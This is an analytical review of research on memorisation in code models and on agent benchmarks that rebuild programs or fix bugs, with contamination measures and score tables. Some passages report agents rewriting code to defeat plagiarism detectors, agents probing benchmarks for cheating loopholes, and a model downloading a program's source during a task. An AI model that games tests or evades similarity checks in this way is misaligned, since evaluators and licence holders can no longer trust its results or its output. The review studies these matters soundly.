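The reference model separates memory from skill. Ideally, an experimenter would train the same model twice, once with the function and once without it, but repeating that for thousands of functions would take far too much computing. Meeus and colleagues instead used copies saved earlier in training. For OLMo 3, an open model, the reference was the copy from just before the training stage that contained the functions. If the tested model and the reference both write equivalent code, the function may be one that a competent model would write anyway. This happened often enough to matter, with the reference for the larger OLMo 3 model matching the behaviour of up to 6.3% of the C functions.

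The study covered four models: OLMo 3 with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), StarCoder with 15 billion and CrystalCoder with 7 billion. The functions for OLMo 3 were in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go, and those for the other two models were all in Python. Most sets held 5,000 functions. Each prompt contained the function's first line and the code just before it, up to 250 tokens in total, with no description of what the function should do.

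The share of functions that met all three conditions was 1.0% to 3.4% for the larger OLMo 3 model, 0.7% to 2.8% for the smaller one, and 0.3% to 0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The larger OLMo 3 model's version was completely restructured but behaved identically to the original on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none. The BLEU score was 0.26, so a text comparison would have missed the match.

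Text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the larger OLMo 3 model had memorised according to the behaviour test. Of the functions it did flag, 66.9% did not behave like the original, and often the two texts shared only routine code or documentation. *E2E-SWE* (2026) measured textual overlap in repositories that agents had rebuilt, but such overlap can be low even when a model largely remembers the code, and high when the code does something else.

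### Size, repetition and the limits of the result

The larger OLMo 3 model functionally memorised 20% to 70% more than the smaller one, although both had the same training data. The rate of functional memorisation also varied by language, from 1.7% in Java and Go to 3.4% in C and Rust. If a similar gap appeared in large programs, memorisation could distort a ranking of languages as well as inflate the scores. But the functions were different in each language, which may explain the gap.

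Functional memorisation seems to come from training on the same logic written in many ways. Meeus and colleagues searched the training data for near-duplicates of each Python function, and separated those with similar text from those with similar meaning but different text. Functions that the model reproduced in different wording had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Functions that it reproduced nearly word for word had an average of 4.8 near-duplicates in text, compared with 0.2.

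Famous programs probably fit that pattern, because people have reimplemented them many times. Results for random functions from the corpus may therefore be a poor guide to how much of Git a model remembers. Repetition also makes it less clear what counts as memory, because most people would call it knowledge if a programmer read 83 versions of a routine and then wrote another.

The way the functions were chosen makes it hard to apply the percentages to language comparisons. A language model picked functions with distinctive logic, such as a company's business rules, and 7% to 10% of those it examined qualified. Its instructions excluded algorithms from textbooks and papers. Much of a zstd decoder consists of published algorithms, so the filter would probably have removed it. The functions were also 10 to 50 lines long, far shorter than a decoder or the C compiler Claude wrote. The prompt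 and the answer always used the same programming language.

The imperfect reference models could bias the counts in either direction. Some of the OLMo 3 functions had already appeared in earlier training, and StarCoder's reference had trained on a corpus that included the same Python code. If the reference has also memorised a function, the comparison misses the other model's memorisation of it, so the counts may be too low. But the later copies had more training overall and may have become better at programming, which would make the counts too high.

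The commercial models in recent language comparisons are newer and probably much larger. The effect of size suggests that they have memorised more, but outsiders can't repeat the test on them without their training data and earlier copies. The test would also be slow on a whole program, because each function takes two to five minutes. Meeus and colleagues tried a faster method, in which a language model judges whether two functions do the same thing. The best judge found 68% of the Python functions that behaved alike and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Since only about 2% of the functions behaved alike, roughly 40% of those it flagged would be false alarms.

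### Does memory cross from one language to another?

The best evidence that a model's memory can cross languages comes from human languages. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu et al., 2025) tested models on passages from 20 books in ten languages, including new translations into languages with little written material, such as Sesotho and Tahitian. The models had to name the book and author, fill in a character's name or continue the passage. They could recall content even when the training data contained no direct translation. However, naming a book is much easier than reciting it, just as knowing how Git stores a commit is easier than reproducing Git's code.

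Training on translated test answers can also raise a model's scores. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes models trained on translations of English benchmarks. Their scores on the English originals rose substantially, though not to the near-perfect level of models trained on the originals. French, German, Italian and Spanish translations helped more than Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones. This is only an analogy, but memorised code might also transfer more easily between similar programming languages.

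*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) reports a related effect in machine translation, where a model that has memorised a text in the target language gets better at translating it from many source languages. The equivalent for code would be a model recalling an existing OCaml version of a program rather than rewriting the C version.

Research on the internals of code models makes transfer between languages plausible. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, compared internal activity for 11 programming languages and English. They could not isolate units specific to any language that closely resembled several others. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports some units specialised for single languages, along with middle layers that represent concepts independently of language. Such layers could let a model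 reproduce in OCaml what it memorised in C. They could also let it apply general programming skill across languages, so the finding fits both explanations of why scores converge.

The closest experiment on code found no significant benefit from having the code in the training data. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two older models, LLaMA with 33 billion parameters and StarCoder, translated functions from Java to C# and from Python to Java. In separate tests of 100 functions, a model's training data included only the function to translate, only its translation, or both in separate files. The last case resembles a famous program with public versions in several languages. The models did not score significantly better in any of these tests than on control functions, which the researchers had altered so that the models would not have seen them.

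This is only weak evidence against the objection. The researchers made the controls by changing parts of the names, such as turning `fieldName` into `fieldIdentifier`, and keeping the logic, so the controls were Type 2 clones of code in the training data. A model that remembered the logic could use it on the controls as well, and the comparison would then show no difference even if memory helped with both. The researchers also gave the models the source function, which left little for memory to add, and scored the translations by similarity to a reference translation without running them.

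A memorised translation can inflate scores when the model has seen the source and its translation together. Yang and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 on such pairs, then tested it on the same pairs without further training for the task. Its scores rose by 16% to 66% on one measure of similarity. They could not run this test on the two larger models, because the same function in two languages rarely appears in one file.

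With so little evidence, benchmark designers have made opposite assumptions. In *RepoZero*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) have agents rebuild Python software in JavaScript and C or C++ software in Rust, and they treat the change of language as a defence against memorised answers. The change rules out copying the original text, but a model could still rewrite memorised code in the new language or recall an existing JavaScript or Rust version. Davis, Khillan and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in *ParEval-Repo*, whose tasks move scientific programs from one parallel-computing system to another. They chose all but one of the programs because no public version existed for the target system, which guards against recall of a finished answer. A model might still remember the original program, but the task supplies that program anyway.

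### Can agents disguise whole programs?

Models can rewrite code in another form when they have the original. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) gave agents the source code of six Python projects and had them redesign each one from scratch in Python. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus, and each rewrote every project three times. Of the 54 rewrites, 46 passed a small set of behaviour tests, and 42 scored below 25% similarity to their originals on JPlag, a code plagiarism detector. Unrelated projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the rewrites scored no higher than that against their originals.

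The scores varied widely between identical runs. Three attempts by Claude at the same project scored 48%, 2% and 39%. Such scores also matter in licensing disputes. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings, released an AI-assisted rewrite under a new licence. When the original author objected, the maintainer cited a JPlag score of 1.29%. Moumoula and colleagues take no side in the dispute, but their results show that an agent can reach a score in that range even when it can read the original code.

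They also tested whether small shared details could reveal copying where overall similarity could not. They listed details of each original, such as distinctive strings, settings and library calls, and found that the rewrites kept an average of 44.5% of them. One of the researchers then wrote a separate version of each project without copying, and those versions contained 49.7%. Such details can match without copying because, for instance, any face-swapping program is likely to use the same image libraries. The comparison is limited because there was only one such version per project and its author had read the originals. Even so, it suggests that anyone who cites shared details as proof that an agent remembered a program must show that independent versions lack them.

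These results don't show whether the agents worked from memory or from reading, because the agents had the source code. The models may also have seen these public projects in training, and Moumoula and colleagues say they cannot tell the two influences apart. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code Generated by ChatGPT* (Colombo, Mariani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, tested ChatGPT without showing it the original code. It used JPlag to compare the Java methods ChatGPT wrote with the public originals. Telling the model to avoid copying had no reliable effect, so a similar instruction in a language comparison may not help much. But the study covered only single methods, and its text-based measure would have missed most functional memorisation.

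*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the conditions of a language comparison. Its agents, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol, first described the behaviour of real repositories in detail. They then rebuilt the software from those descriptions without access to the source code, sometimes in another language. The best similarity detector that could handle every case scored 0.66 at telling related pairs of programs from unrelated ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given 20 candidates, it ranked the true source first 22% of the time. In only 1% of cases, it ranked the true source first and also found the rebuilt program more similar to that source than independent programs of the same kind were.

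The detectors' failure is poor evidence that the agents worked without memorised code, since heavy restyling would produce the same result. A smaller but more informative experiment by Hu and colleagues compared rebuilding 29 repositories from a detailed description of behaviour with rebuilding them from a statement of purpose alone. With the detailed descriptions, 24 of the 29 rebuilt programs passed every behaviour check. With only the purpose, none reached the required 99%. If the model had remembered these programs well and recognised them from their purpose, it should have reproduced at least some of the missing behaviour exactly. It may not have recognised them, and most of the repositories are far less famous than Git, but for ordinary software the model seems to have relied mainly on the detailed description.

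## How do agents score when they rebuild existing programs, and how much is memory?

The best model in an October 2026 benchmark wrote 68% of the programs correctly when given a full specification. Agents do much worse when they have to work out what a program does by running the original, because they usually miss some of its details. Three Claude models reproduced much of the original source from memory in 13% to 16% of the October benchmark's tasks, but excluding those tasks changes their scores by little more than one percentage point. Nobody has measured how much models gain from code that they remember but rewrite in a different style.

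### What the agents can see

A replication task requires an agent to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) turned 200 open-source programs into such tasks, ranging from a 212-line tool to the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The agent receives the finished program, its usage documentation, and files such as images that it could not easily make itself. It can run the program but cannot read it, access the internet or see the tests. It may write in any language. Luu later adapted one of the tasks, Pandoc, to compare languages.

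A separate agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the tests with access to the source code. It ran the original program on varied inputs, recorded the results, and wrote more tests for source lines that its earlier tests had not run. The researchers then removed any test that the original failed or that a dummy program could pass. This left nearly 249,000 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests covered an average of 80% of the source lines, compared with 57% for the projects' own tests. About a fifth of the tests came from the projects' public test suites, so a model may have seen some of them in training, as well as the program.

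*MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, has only 25 programs but gives the agent more help. The agent can run the original program, read its documentation, and see some of the tests. It can also use a tool to score its code against those tests as often as it likes. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden, to catch programs that store the expected answers. A task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test. Epoch AI told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded with the current setup.

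*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, extends the idea to 250 applications with graphical interfaces, 50 each for Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. An agent clicks through the running application, writes its own version and compares the two. Hidden tests then check the text, the results of actions and the appearance of the agent's version. People reviewed every test, and the original application had to pass them all.

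In *E2E-SWE*, agents start with a written specification and an empty folder, and have no original program to run. Each of the 186 tasks comes from a public repository in one of 11 languages. More than half of the repositories are in Python, and the median repository has about 7,400 lines. For each task, a software engineer working with a language model wrote new tests, then a specification that covered everything the tests would check. The median task has 38 tests, which the agent never sees.

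### Few exact copies

Yang and colleagues tested nine models for the launch in May 2026, and none completely rebuilt any of the 200 programs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the programs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not reach 95% on any program. About one run in nine passed at least 75% of its tests.

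Within a week, Lieret (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a task at two effort settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. This is only one task, but it directly shows a model reaching the same result in two very different languages.

The score has risen slowly since then. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page from around September, lists a score of 7.00% that appears to be for ProgramBench. Its margin of error, 1.81 points, matches 14 successes in 200 tasks. Two of the 66 ranked models scored higher.

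Mid-2026 ProgramBench scores for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, may actually belong to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. When outside organisations tested Fable 5 at that time, safety filters sent some of its prompts to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened to all ProgramBench prompts. The benchmark's prompt describes the job as reverse engineering, which may have triggered the cybersecurity filter.

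These resolve rates look worse than the programs probably are, because one failed test in hundreds is enough to fail a task. Suppose an agent's program had a 99.5% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the tests were independent. The chance of passing all of them would be

0.995⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 2%.

At 99.9% per test, the chance of passing every test would be about 46%. Real tests are not independent, since one bug often causes many to fail, but a small improvement in a program can still produce a large jump in the resolve rate. Yang and colleagues defend requiring every test to pass, arguing that even one failure can reveal a fundamental flaw. Some failures do, but a user might never notice others.

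The same gap between partial and complete success appears in *RECREATIONWORLD*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 58.1%, but it passed every programmatic (non-visual) test on only 2.8% of the applications. Agents reproduced the fixed parts of an interface more reliably than its interactions and calculated results. This would be expected if they were mostly rebuilding what they saw on the screen, because an agent that had recalled the source code should have got many of the calculations right too.

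### Why one model did so much better on MirrorCode

Claude Opus 4.7 completed nothing in ProgramBench at launch, but it very nearly completed a large program in MirrorCode. The program, gotree, is a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees in biology, with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 worked on it for 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on a rarely used command for editing dates. Under the benchmark's rule these versions still fail, though Epoch reasonably treats them as nearly perfect copies.

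Agents put far less effort into ProgramBench than into MirrorCode. In ProgramBench, runs with Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program, about a sixty-fifth of the cost of the gotree run. Runs with GPT-5.4 cost $0.33 and used only 16 model calls. Yang and colleagues allowed six hours and 1,000 steps, but in 98% of sessions the agent submitted its work before reaching a limit. They conclude that the limits did not hold the models back. That seems right, but an agent that cannot see any tests has little evidence that its program is incomplete. In MirrorCode, an agent can run the visible tests, find the failures and continue. One agent worked on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks for 19 days, at a cost of $2,600.

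The benchmarks also use different kinds of programs. For MirrorCode, Epoch selected a small number that it considered feasible to rebuild from the information given, while ProgramBench used 200, including some of the most complex command-line software. Neither benchmark's result therefore applies to rebuilding software in general. A team that gives an agent good tests and a large budget is closer to MirrorCode's conditions.

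Epoch AI keeps a leaderboard for the 15 medium and large programs. Agents build each program in two languages, usually Go and the low-resource language Ada, for 30 tasks. They attempt every task three times, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. The score is the average rate of complete solutions across the programs. It combines both languages, so it cannot show whether a language's popularity matters on large programs. Epoch also warns against comparing this score with the results in its research paper, which used more programs and languages and mostly smaller budgets.

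### Can anyone pass ProgramBench's tests?

Programmers soon objected that some ProgramBench tasks were impossible in practice. The agent that wrote the tests could read the program's source code, which was hidden from the agent being tested. Critics found that the FFmpeg documentation in the task was little more than an introduction with references to online manuals, which the agent could not open. Another critic found that the tests for seqtk, a tool for genetic sequences, used two subcommands missing from the agent's documentation, so an agent might never discover them by running the program.

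Yang and colleagues anticipated much of this. They argue that every test checks behaviour the agent could have observed by running the same command on the original program, which it has. They removed tests whose results varied from run to run, audited all 200 tasks, and reported no tests that used undocumented options or subcommands. In five tasks, the output might have depended on details such as the rounding of decimals, but they found no tests that relied on this. They regard the search for obscure behaviour as part of the challenge, because a careful engineer would also have to look for it.

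This shows that a solution exists, but not that an agent could reasonably find it. If the critic is right about seqtk, the audit also missed at least one case. Yang and colleagues estimate that an average task would take a person or a team days, weeks or months, but they didn't have anyone attempt the tasks. We would learn more from having experienced engineers try to rebuild even ten of the programs than from arguing about what is possible in principle.

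The dispute also affects what the scores can show about memory. If the documentation leaves out a subcommand, an agent that remembers the source can still include it, but one that doesn't probably won't. Tests of undocumented behaviour could therefore reward memorisation, even though the benchmark's designers worked hard to hide the source. *E2E-SWE* avoids much of this problem by stating the tested behaviour in the specification. Claude Opus 5 examined the failures in 744 attempts and attributed at least one failure to the task in 3.9% of them. If those failures hadn't counted, another 2.2% of all the attempts would have succeeded. These rates are only estimates because a language model made the judgements, but they suggest that the agents were responsible for most of the failures on that benchmark.

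Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is an attempt to repair the original design. It has 50 new tasks of the same kind, and most of the changes concern the tests and the checks on them:

- Five different models explore each program in up to 15 independent attempts and propose tests. The original pipeline relied on one model.
- A further process removes tests that repeat each other, so that an agent does not earn credit many times for one behaviour.
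- Reviewing agents look for leaked source code, weak tests and unfair requirements. Other agents repair the faults, and the reviewers check the task again.
- Some agents try to cheat, to find loopholes before the benchmark is in use.
- People decide the unclear cases and have the final say on every task.

These changes should make partial scores more meaningful, since a program can no longer gain most of its marks from a simple behaviour that many tests repeat. Agents must still discover the reference program's behaviour by experiment, which Vetto regards as the point of the exercise. Vetto notes that four of the leading agents in the original study spent 23% to 34% of their actions running the reference program.

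### Do low scores mean that models don't remember?

Press (2026), another of ProgramBench's creators, answered the complaint about public source code by arguing that models that had memorised the answers would not have scored about 0% in the first results. This argument holds for complete memorisation. A model that could write out a program's complete source would have passed all its tests, and none of the nine models in the launch results did so for even a small program. But a model that remembered half of a program would also have scored zero on the strict measure, while passing far more tests than it otherwise would have. The argument also applies only to the models of that time. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, reproduces large amounts of source code in *E2E-SWE*.

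Vetto's tasks also come from public repositories, but it argues that a model that saw a program's code in training cannot necessarily recover that code from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", a finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer when given B and asked for A. Similarly, a model might explain what a piece of code does when shown the code, yet fail to retrieve the code from the program's behaviour.

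The distinction between exposure and recall is sound, but the analogy is less convincing because the agent usually has more information than the program's behaviour. In early trials of ProgramBench with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 identified a program's repository, typically from its help text, and downloaded the source. An agent without internet access can recognise the program in the same way and then go from its name to its code, the direction in which a model would have learned the connection. The benchmark's instructions tell agents not to use outside sources even if they recognise the program, but this can't stop a model from drawing on its training.

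Yang and colleagues tried to interfere with recall by making each agent write in a different language from the original program's. Normally, half of the runs used the original language. If the agents had been copying remembered code, the change should have lowered their scores. Scores dropped noticeably for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, but improved by 4.2% for all three GPT models and stayed about the same for the others.

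The drop in the Claude scores is consistent with memory, but those models may also have been choosing the language that suited each program best. The improvement in the GPT scores shows that the choice of language also matters, because losing access to remembered code is unlikely to raise scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rule pushed models towards languages they handled better, and the share of programs in Python did rise from 36% to 51%. As with *RepoZero*, changing the language also doesn't prevent restyling.

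Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them, and expects the same abilities to carry over to programs that a model has never seen.

The successes are more useful evidence than the failures. They suggest an agent can rebuild a substantial program without detectable memory of it, although a screen can only rule out the kind of memory it tests for. The failures show that some memory of a program is not enough to rebuild it. They don't show that memory didn't help, because well-known programs are often larger and harder to rebuild.

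Some evidence also suggests that models can learn to rebuild programs. Alibaba's researchers trained two Qwen models on 35,000 records of agents rebuilding graphical applications, after removing tasks that duplicated those in the evaluations. Both models then did better on ProgramBench and on four other benchmarks, with gains of up to 17.9 points. The training taught the models how to explore, build and check a program, and they checked their own output more often. This shows that a higher score on replication tasks need not come from remembering the programs, though it does not show how much the leading models remember.

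### Measuring copied code

The most direct evidence of copying comes from *E2E-SWE*, whose authors compared the agents' code with the original repositories. They split each file into tokens, here meaning small units of code such as names and symbols, and took every run of 12 neighbouring tokens. Containment is the share of these runs in the agent's code that also occur in the original:

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

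G₁₂ is the collection of 12-token runs in the generated code, and R₁₂ is the collection in the reference code. A run that occurs several times counts several times, as long as both collections contain it that often.

A smaller version with runs of three tokens is easy to check by hand. Suppose the original contains this line:

```python
fee = base + weight * rate
```

It has seven tokens and therefore five runs: `fee = base`, `= base +`, `base + weight`, `+ weight *` and `weight * rate`. Here are two lines that an agent might write:

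| Agent's line | Runs | Also in the original | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fee = base + weight * 2` | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| `fee = base + kg * rate` | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The line that calculates something different scores 80%, while the line that makes the same calculation with a new name for the weight scores 40%.

Longer runs make accidental matches much rarer but make the measure easier to defeat. If an agent writes a 60-token file and copies the first 40 tokens exactly, the file has 60 − 11 = 49 runs of 12 tokens. Of these, 40 − 11 = 29 lie inside the copied part, so containment is 59%. If names count as tokens, renaming a variable that occurs at every tenth token of the copied part leaves no unchanged stretch longer than nine tokens, so containment falls to zero.

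Containment is the share of the agent's code that matches the original, so it also depends on how much the agent writes. An agent that copied one tenth of a repository and wrote nothing else would have 100% containment, while one that copied the whole repository and added an equal amount of new code would have only about 50%. A high figure therefore doesn't mean that the agent reproduced most of the original.

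The table shows each model's resolve rate, averaged over four runs, and its containment in a single run of the 186 tasks.

| Model | Tasks resolved | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
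| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% | 22.6% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 22.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45.2% | 11.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.7% | 30.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 22.2% | 15.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 31.5% | 0 | 0 |

The agents had no internet access and no copy of the source, so containment near 98% almost certainly comes from training. This is verbatim memorisation at the scale of whole files, far longer than the short functions for which Meeus and colleagues found functional memorisation. The behaviour is concentrated in a few models. Claude Opus 4.6 had no task with containment above 34%, while Opus 4.8 had 24 tasks above 50%.

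Opus 4.6 was one of the two models whose scores fell in ProgramBench when they were forced to change language, yet it shows little verbatim copying in *E2E-SWE*. Either it had been rewriting remembered code in a different style, or the drop in its score had little to do with memory. The two benchmarks also use different programs, so the results may not be comparable.

### Scores without the copied programs

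Memorised code inflates a score only if it helps the agent pass the tests. For the three models that had many tasks above 50% containment, *E2E-SWE* compares the resolve rate on those tasks with the rate on the rest. The rate on the high-containment tasks was 9.6 percentage points higher for Opus 5, 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8 and 0.6 points lower for Fable 5. Opus 5 had only 25 such tasks, so its 9.6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

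These figures are enough to estimate what each model would have scored without its high-containment tasks. The score on the remaining tasks is the overall score minus the gap multiplied by the share of tasks in the high group. For Opus 5 this gives

67.7 − (25/186) × 9.6 ≈ 66.4.

The next table also includes a much harsher calculation that counts every high-containment task as a failure. All the results are approximate because the containment figures come from one run and the overall scores come from four.

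| Model | All tasks | Without high-containment tasks | High-containment tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 66.4% | 57.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 65.4% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 51.2% | 44.6% |

Leaving these tasks out hardly changes the scores, and Opus 5 and Fable 5 stay ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting them as failures would put Sol first, at 61.2%. That is too severe, because Opus 5 and Fable 5 resolve about two thirds of the other tasks and would presumably have resolved many of these without copying, but it gives an upper bound on how much of the scores can depend on code that the measure identifies as largely copied. Copying also cannot explain most of the 29-point gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, because the tasks that Opus 4.8 resolved with high containment account for only about seven points.

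One weakness of this comparison is that the two groups contain different tasks. If the repositories a model remembers best are also harder than average, memory could have raised its success on them from poor to ordinary, leaving almost no gap between the groups. Results on the same 25 or 30 tasks from a model that did not copy, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, would help show whether those tasks are harder.

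An agent can reproduce much of a working program and still fail, because the specifications and tests are new and it must pass every test. A remembered version may differ from the specification in some detail, or the model may recall most of a file but get one function wrong. Copying may also help more when the tests stay closer to the original code. *E2E-SWE* reports results for an older benchmark, NL2Repo-Bench, that uses each repository's own tests. Most models resolved around 10% of its tasks, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 resolved more. Those two also had the most high-containment tasks, which might suggest that memory let them meet requirements missing from the specifications. However, they are also the two strongest models in the comparison, so the result may reflect only general ability.

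### What low containment rules out

GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 61.2% of the 186 tasks and did not exceed 14.4% containment on any of them. This is good evidence that a model can build most of these programs without copying long stretches of the original. Some of the 14.4% may not be copying, because programmers write many routine passages, such as lists of imports, in nearly the same way.

A model with low containment may still be reproducing remembered code in a different style. Renaming one variable removed all the matches in the invented file above, and a model that restructures remembered code would change much more than that. Text comparison also missed most of the functional memorisation that Meeus and colleagues found. The differences between models in the table could therefore partly reflect how closely each model keeps to the wording of what it remembers, and some of the low-scoring models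 may recall as much logic as the Claude models do.

The size and structure of the agents' programs are some evidence that the agents didn't copy the originals' architecture from memory. In ProgramBench, the agents' versions that passed at least 75% of their tests had a median of 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. For four representative models, the agents' versions also had only 10% to 29% as many functions. Agents in *E2E-SWE* and *RECREATIONWORLD* wrote much smaller programs than the originals too. A model that recalled an entire design would be more likely to keep its division into files and functions. The differences are weaker evidence about whether agents copied the logic, because a model could have remembered the central algorithms and put them into one large file.

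Luu's zstd and Pandoc comparisons also used GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's low containment in *E2E-SWE* makes it unlikely that the agents' versions of those programs were mostly verbatim copies, even when written in the original's language. This evidence is indirect, because the median repository in *E2E-SWE* has 776 GitHub stars, and a model has probably seen far more copies and descriptions of zstd and Pandoc than of a typical repository in the benchmark. Low containment also doesn't rule out the original objection, that the model restyles code it remembers.

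## What was found when bug-fixing benchmarks were checked for remembered answers?

Models remember some of the published fixes to these benchmarks' tasks and can sometimes reproduce them almost word for word. This probably raises their scores, especially where the tests require details missing from the task description, but nobody has measured the total effect. Weak tests have changed model rankings, but no study through November 2026 has shown that remembered fixes do. Agents have also gained a measurable number of passes by looking up the published fix while working on a task.

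### Real issues with public answers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports and feature requests, known as issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code from just before the developers dealt with it. It never sees the tests used for scoring, which, as in SWE-bench Multilingual, came with the developers' own fix. SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, contains 500 of these tasks, chosen after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of them for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

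The answers are public because developers added each fix to a public project. Training data taken from GitHub probably includes the fixed code, along with release notes and discussions that describe it. The fixes are also short, at 14 lines per task in SWE-bench Verified according to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). A model could easily remember a whole fix of that length, but a competent programmer could also write the same one independently.

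### Naming the file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file the fix would have to change. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the developers had changed. On SWE-bench Verified, the model o3 answered correctly up to 76% of the time. On 245 similar tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, no model exceeded 53%. The models had probably trained on those projects too, so the researchers argue that general skill should have produced similar results on both sets.

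In another test, they deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured overlap with the real code much as *E2E-SWE* did, but used runs of five tokens instead of 12. The overlap reached 35% on SWE-bench tasks and 18% on other benchmarks. Runs this short often match by chance, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than the 35% alone.

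Memory of particular fixes is only one possible explanation for these gaps. A model may instead know how a project arranges its files, as a regular contributor would. One issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, includes the line `from sklearn import linear_model`, which makes the folder easy to guess. Liang and colleagues also calculated accuracy without the issues that contained paths or import statements, but a class name can be enough to identify the file.

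The two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty. Engineers screened SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions, which make the file easier to name. Liang and colleagues themselves collected the tasks from other projects, and those descriptions may have been less clear.

The results are good evidence that models from 2025 knew these 12 projects unusually well, but weaker evidence that they remembered the fixes. Knowing which file needs the fix also helps little in a normal run, because an agent with access to the code can usually find that file with a few searches.

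### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

More direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the benchmark, but in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on it and recommended that other developers do the same.

To look for remembered fixes, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the description, the fix and the tests, and could change its approach after each reply. A second model judged how much each reply revealed about the task. All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

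- GPT-5.2 saw part of an issue about a missing username in Django, a web framework. It produced the exact fix, which also checks for a missing password, although the prompt had not mentioned passwords.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word, along with the four lines of code below it that the developers had removed.
- Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another Django task's description and its fix from little more than the task's identification number.

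The password check and the quoted comment are hard to explain without memorization. But OpenAI published only selected examples and did not say how many tasks each model remembered. The questioner in its test also had the answers and many chances to draw them out, which is help that an agent fixing a bug does not get.

OpenAI first suspected a problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of Django had introduced the setting and expected hidden tests to check for new behaviour. It seems to have remembered this from Django's release notes. This counts as knowledge of the original software rather than memory of its code, but it was enough to pass the tests.

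OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that many tests were faulty. It audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the developers' own solution and so rejected other correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

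OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model had often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or at least 16.4% of the 500.

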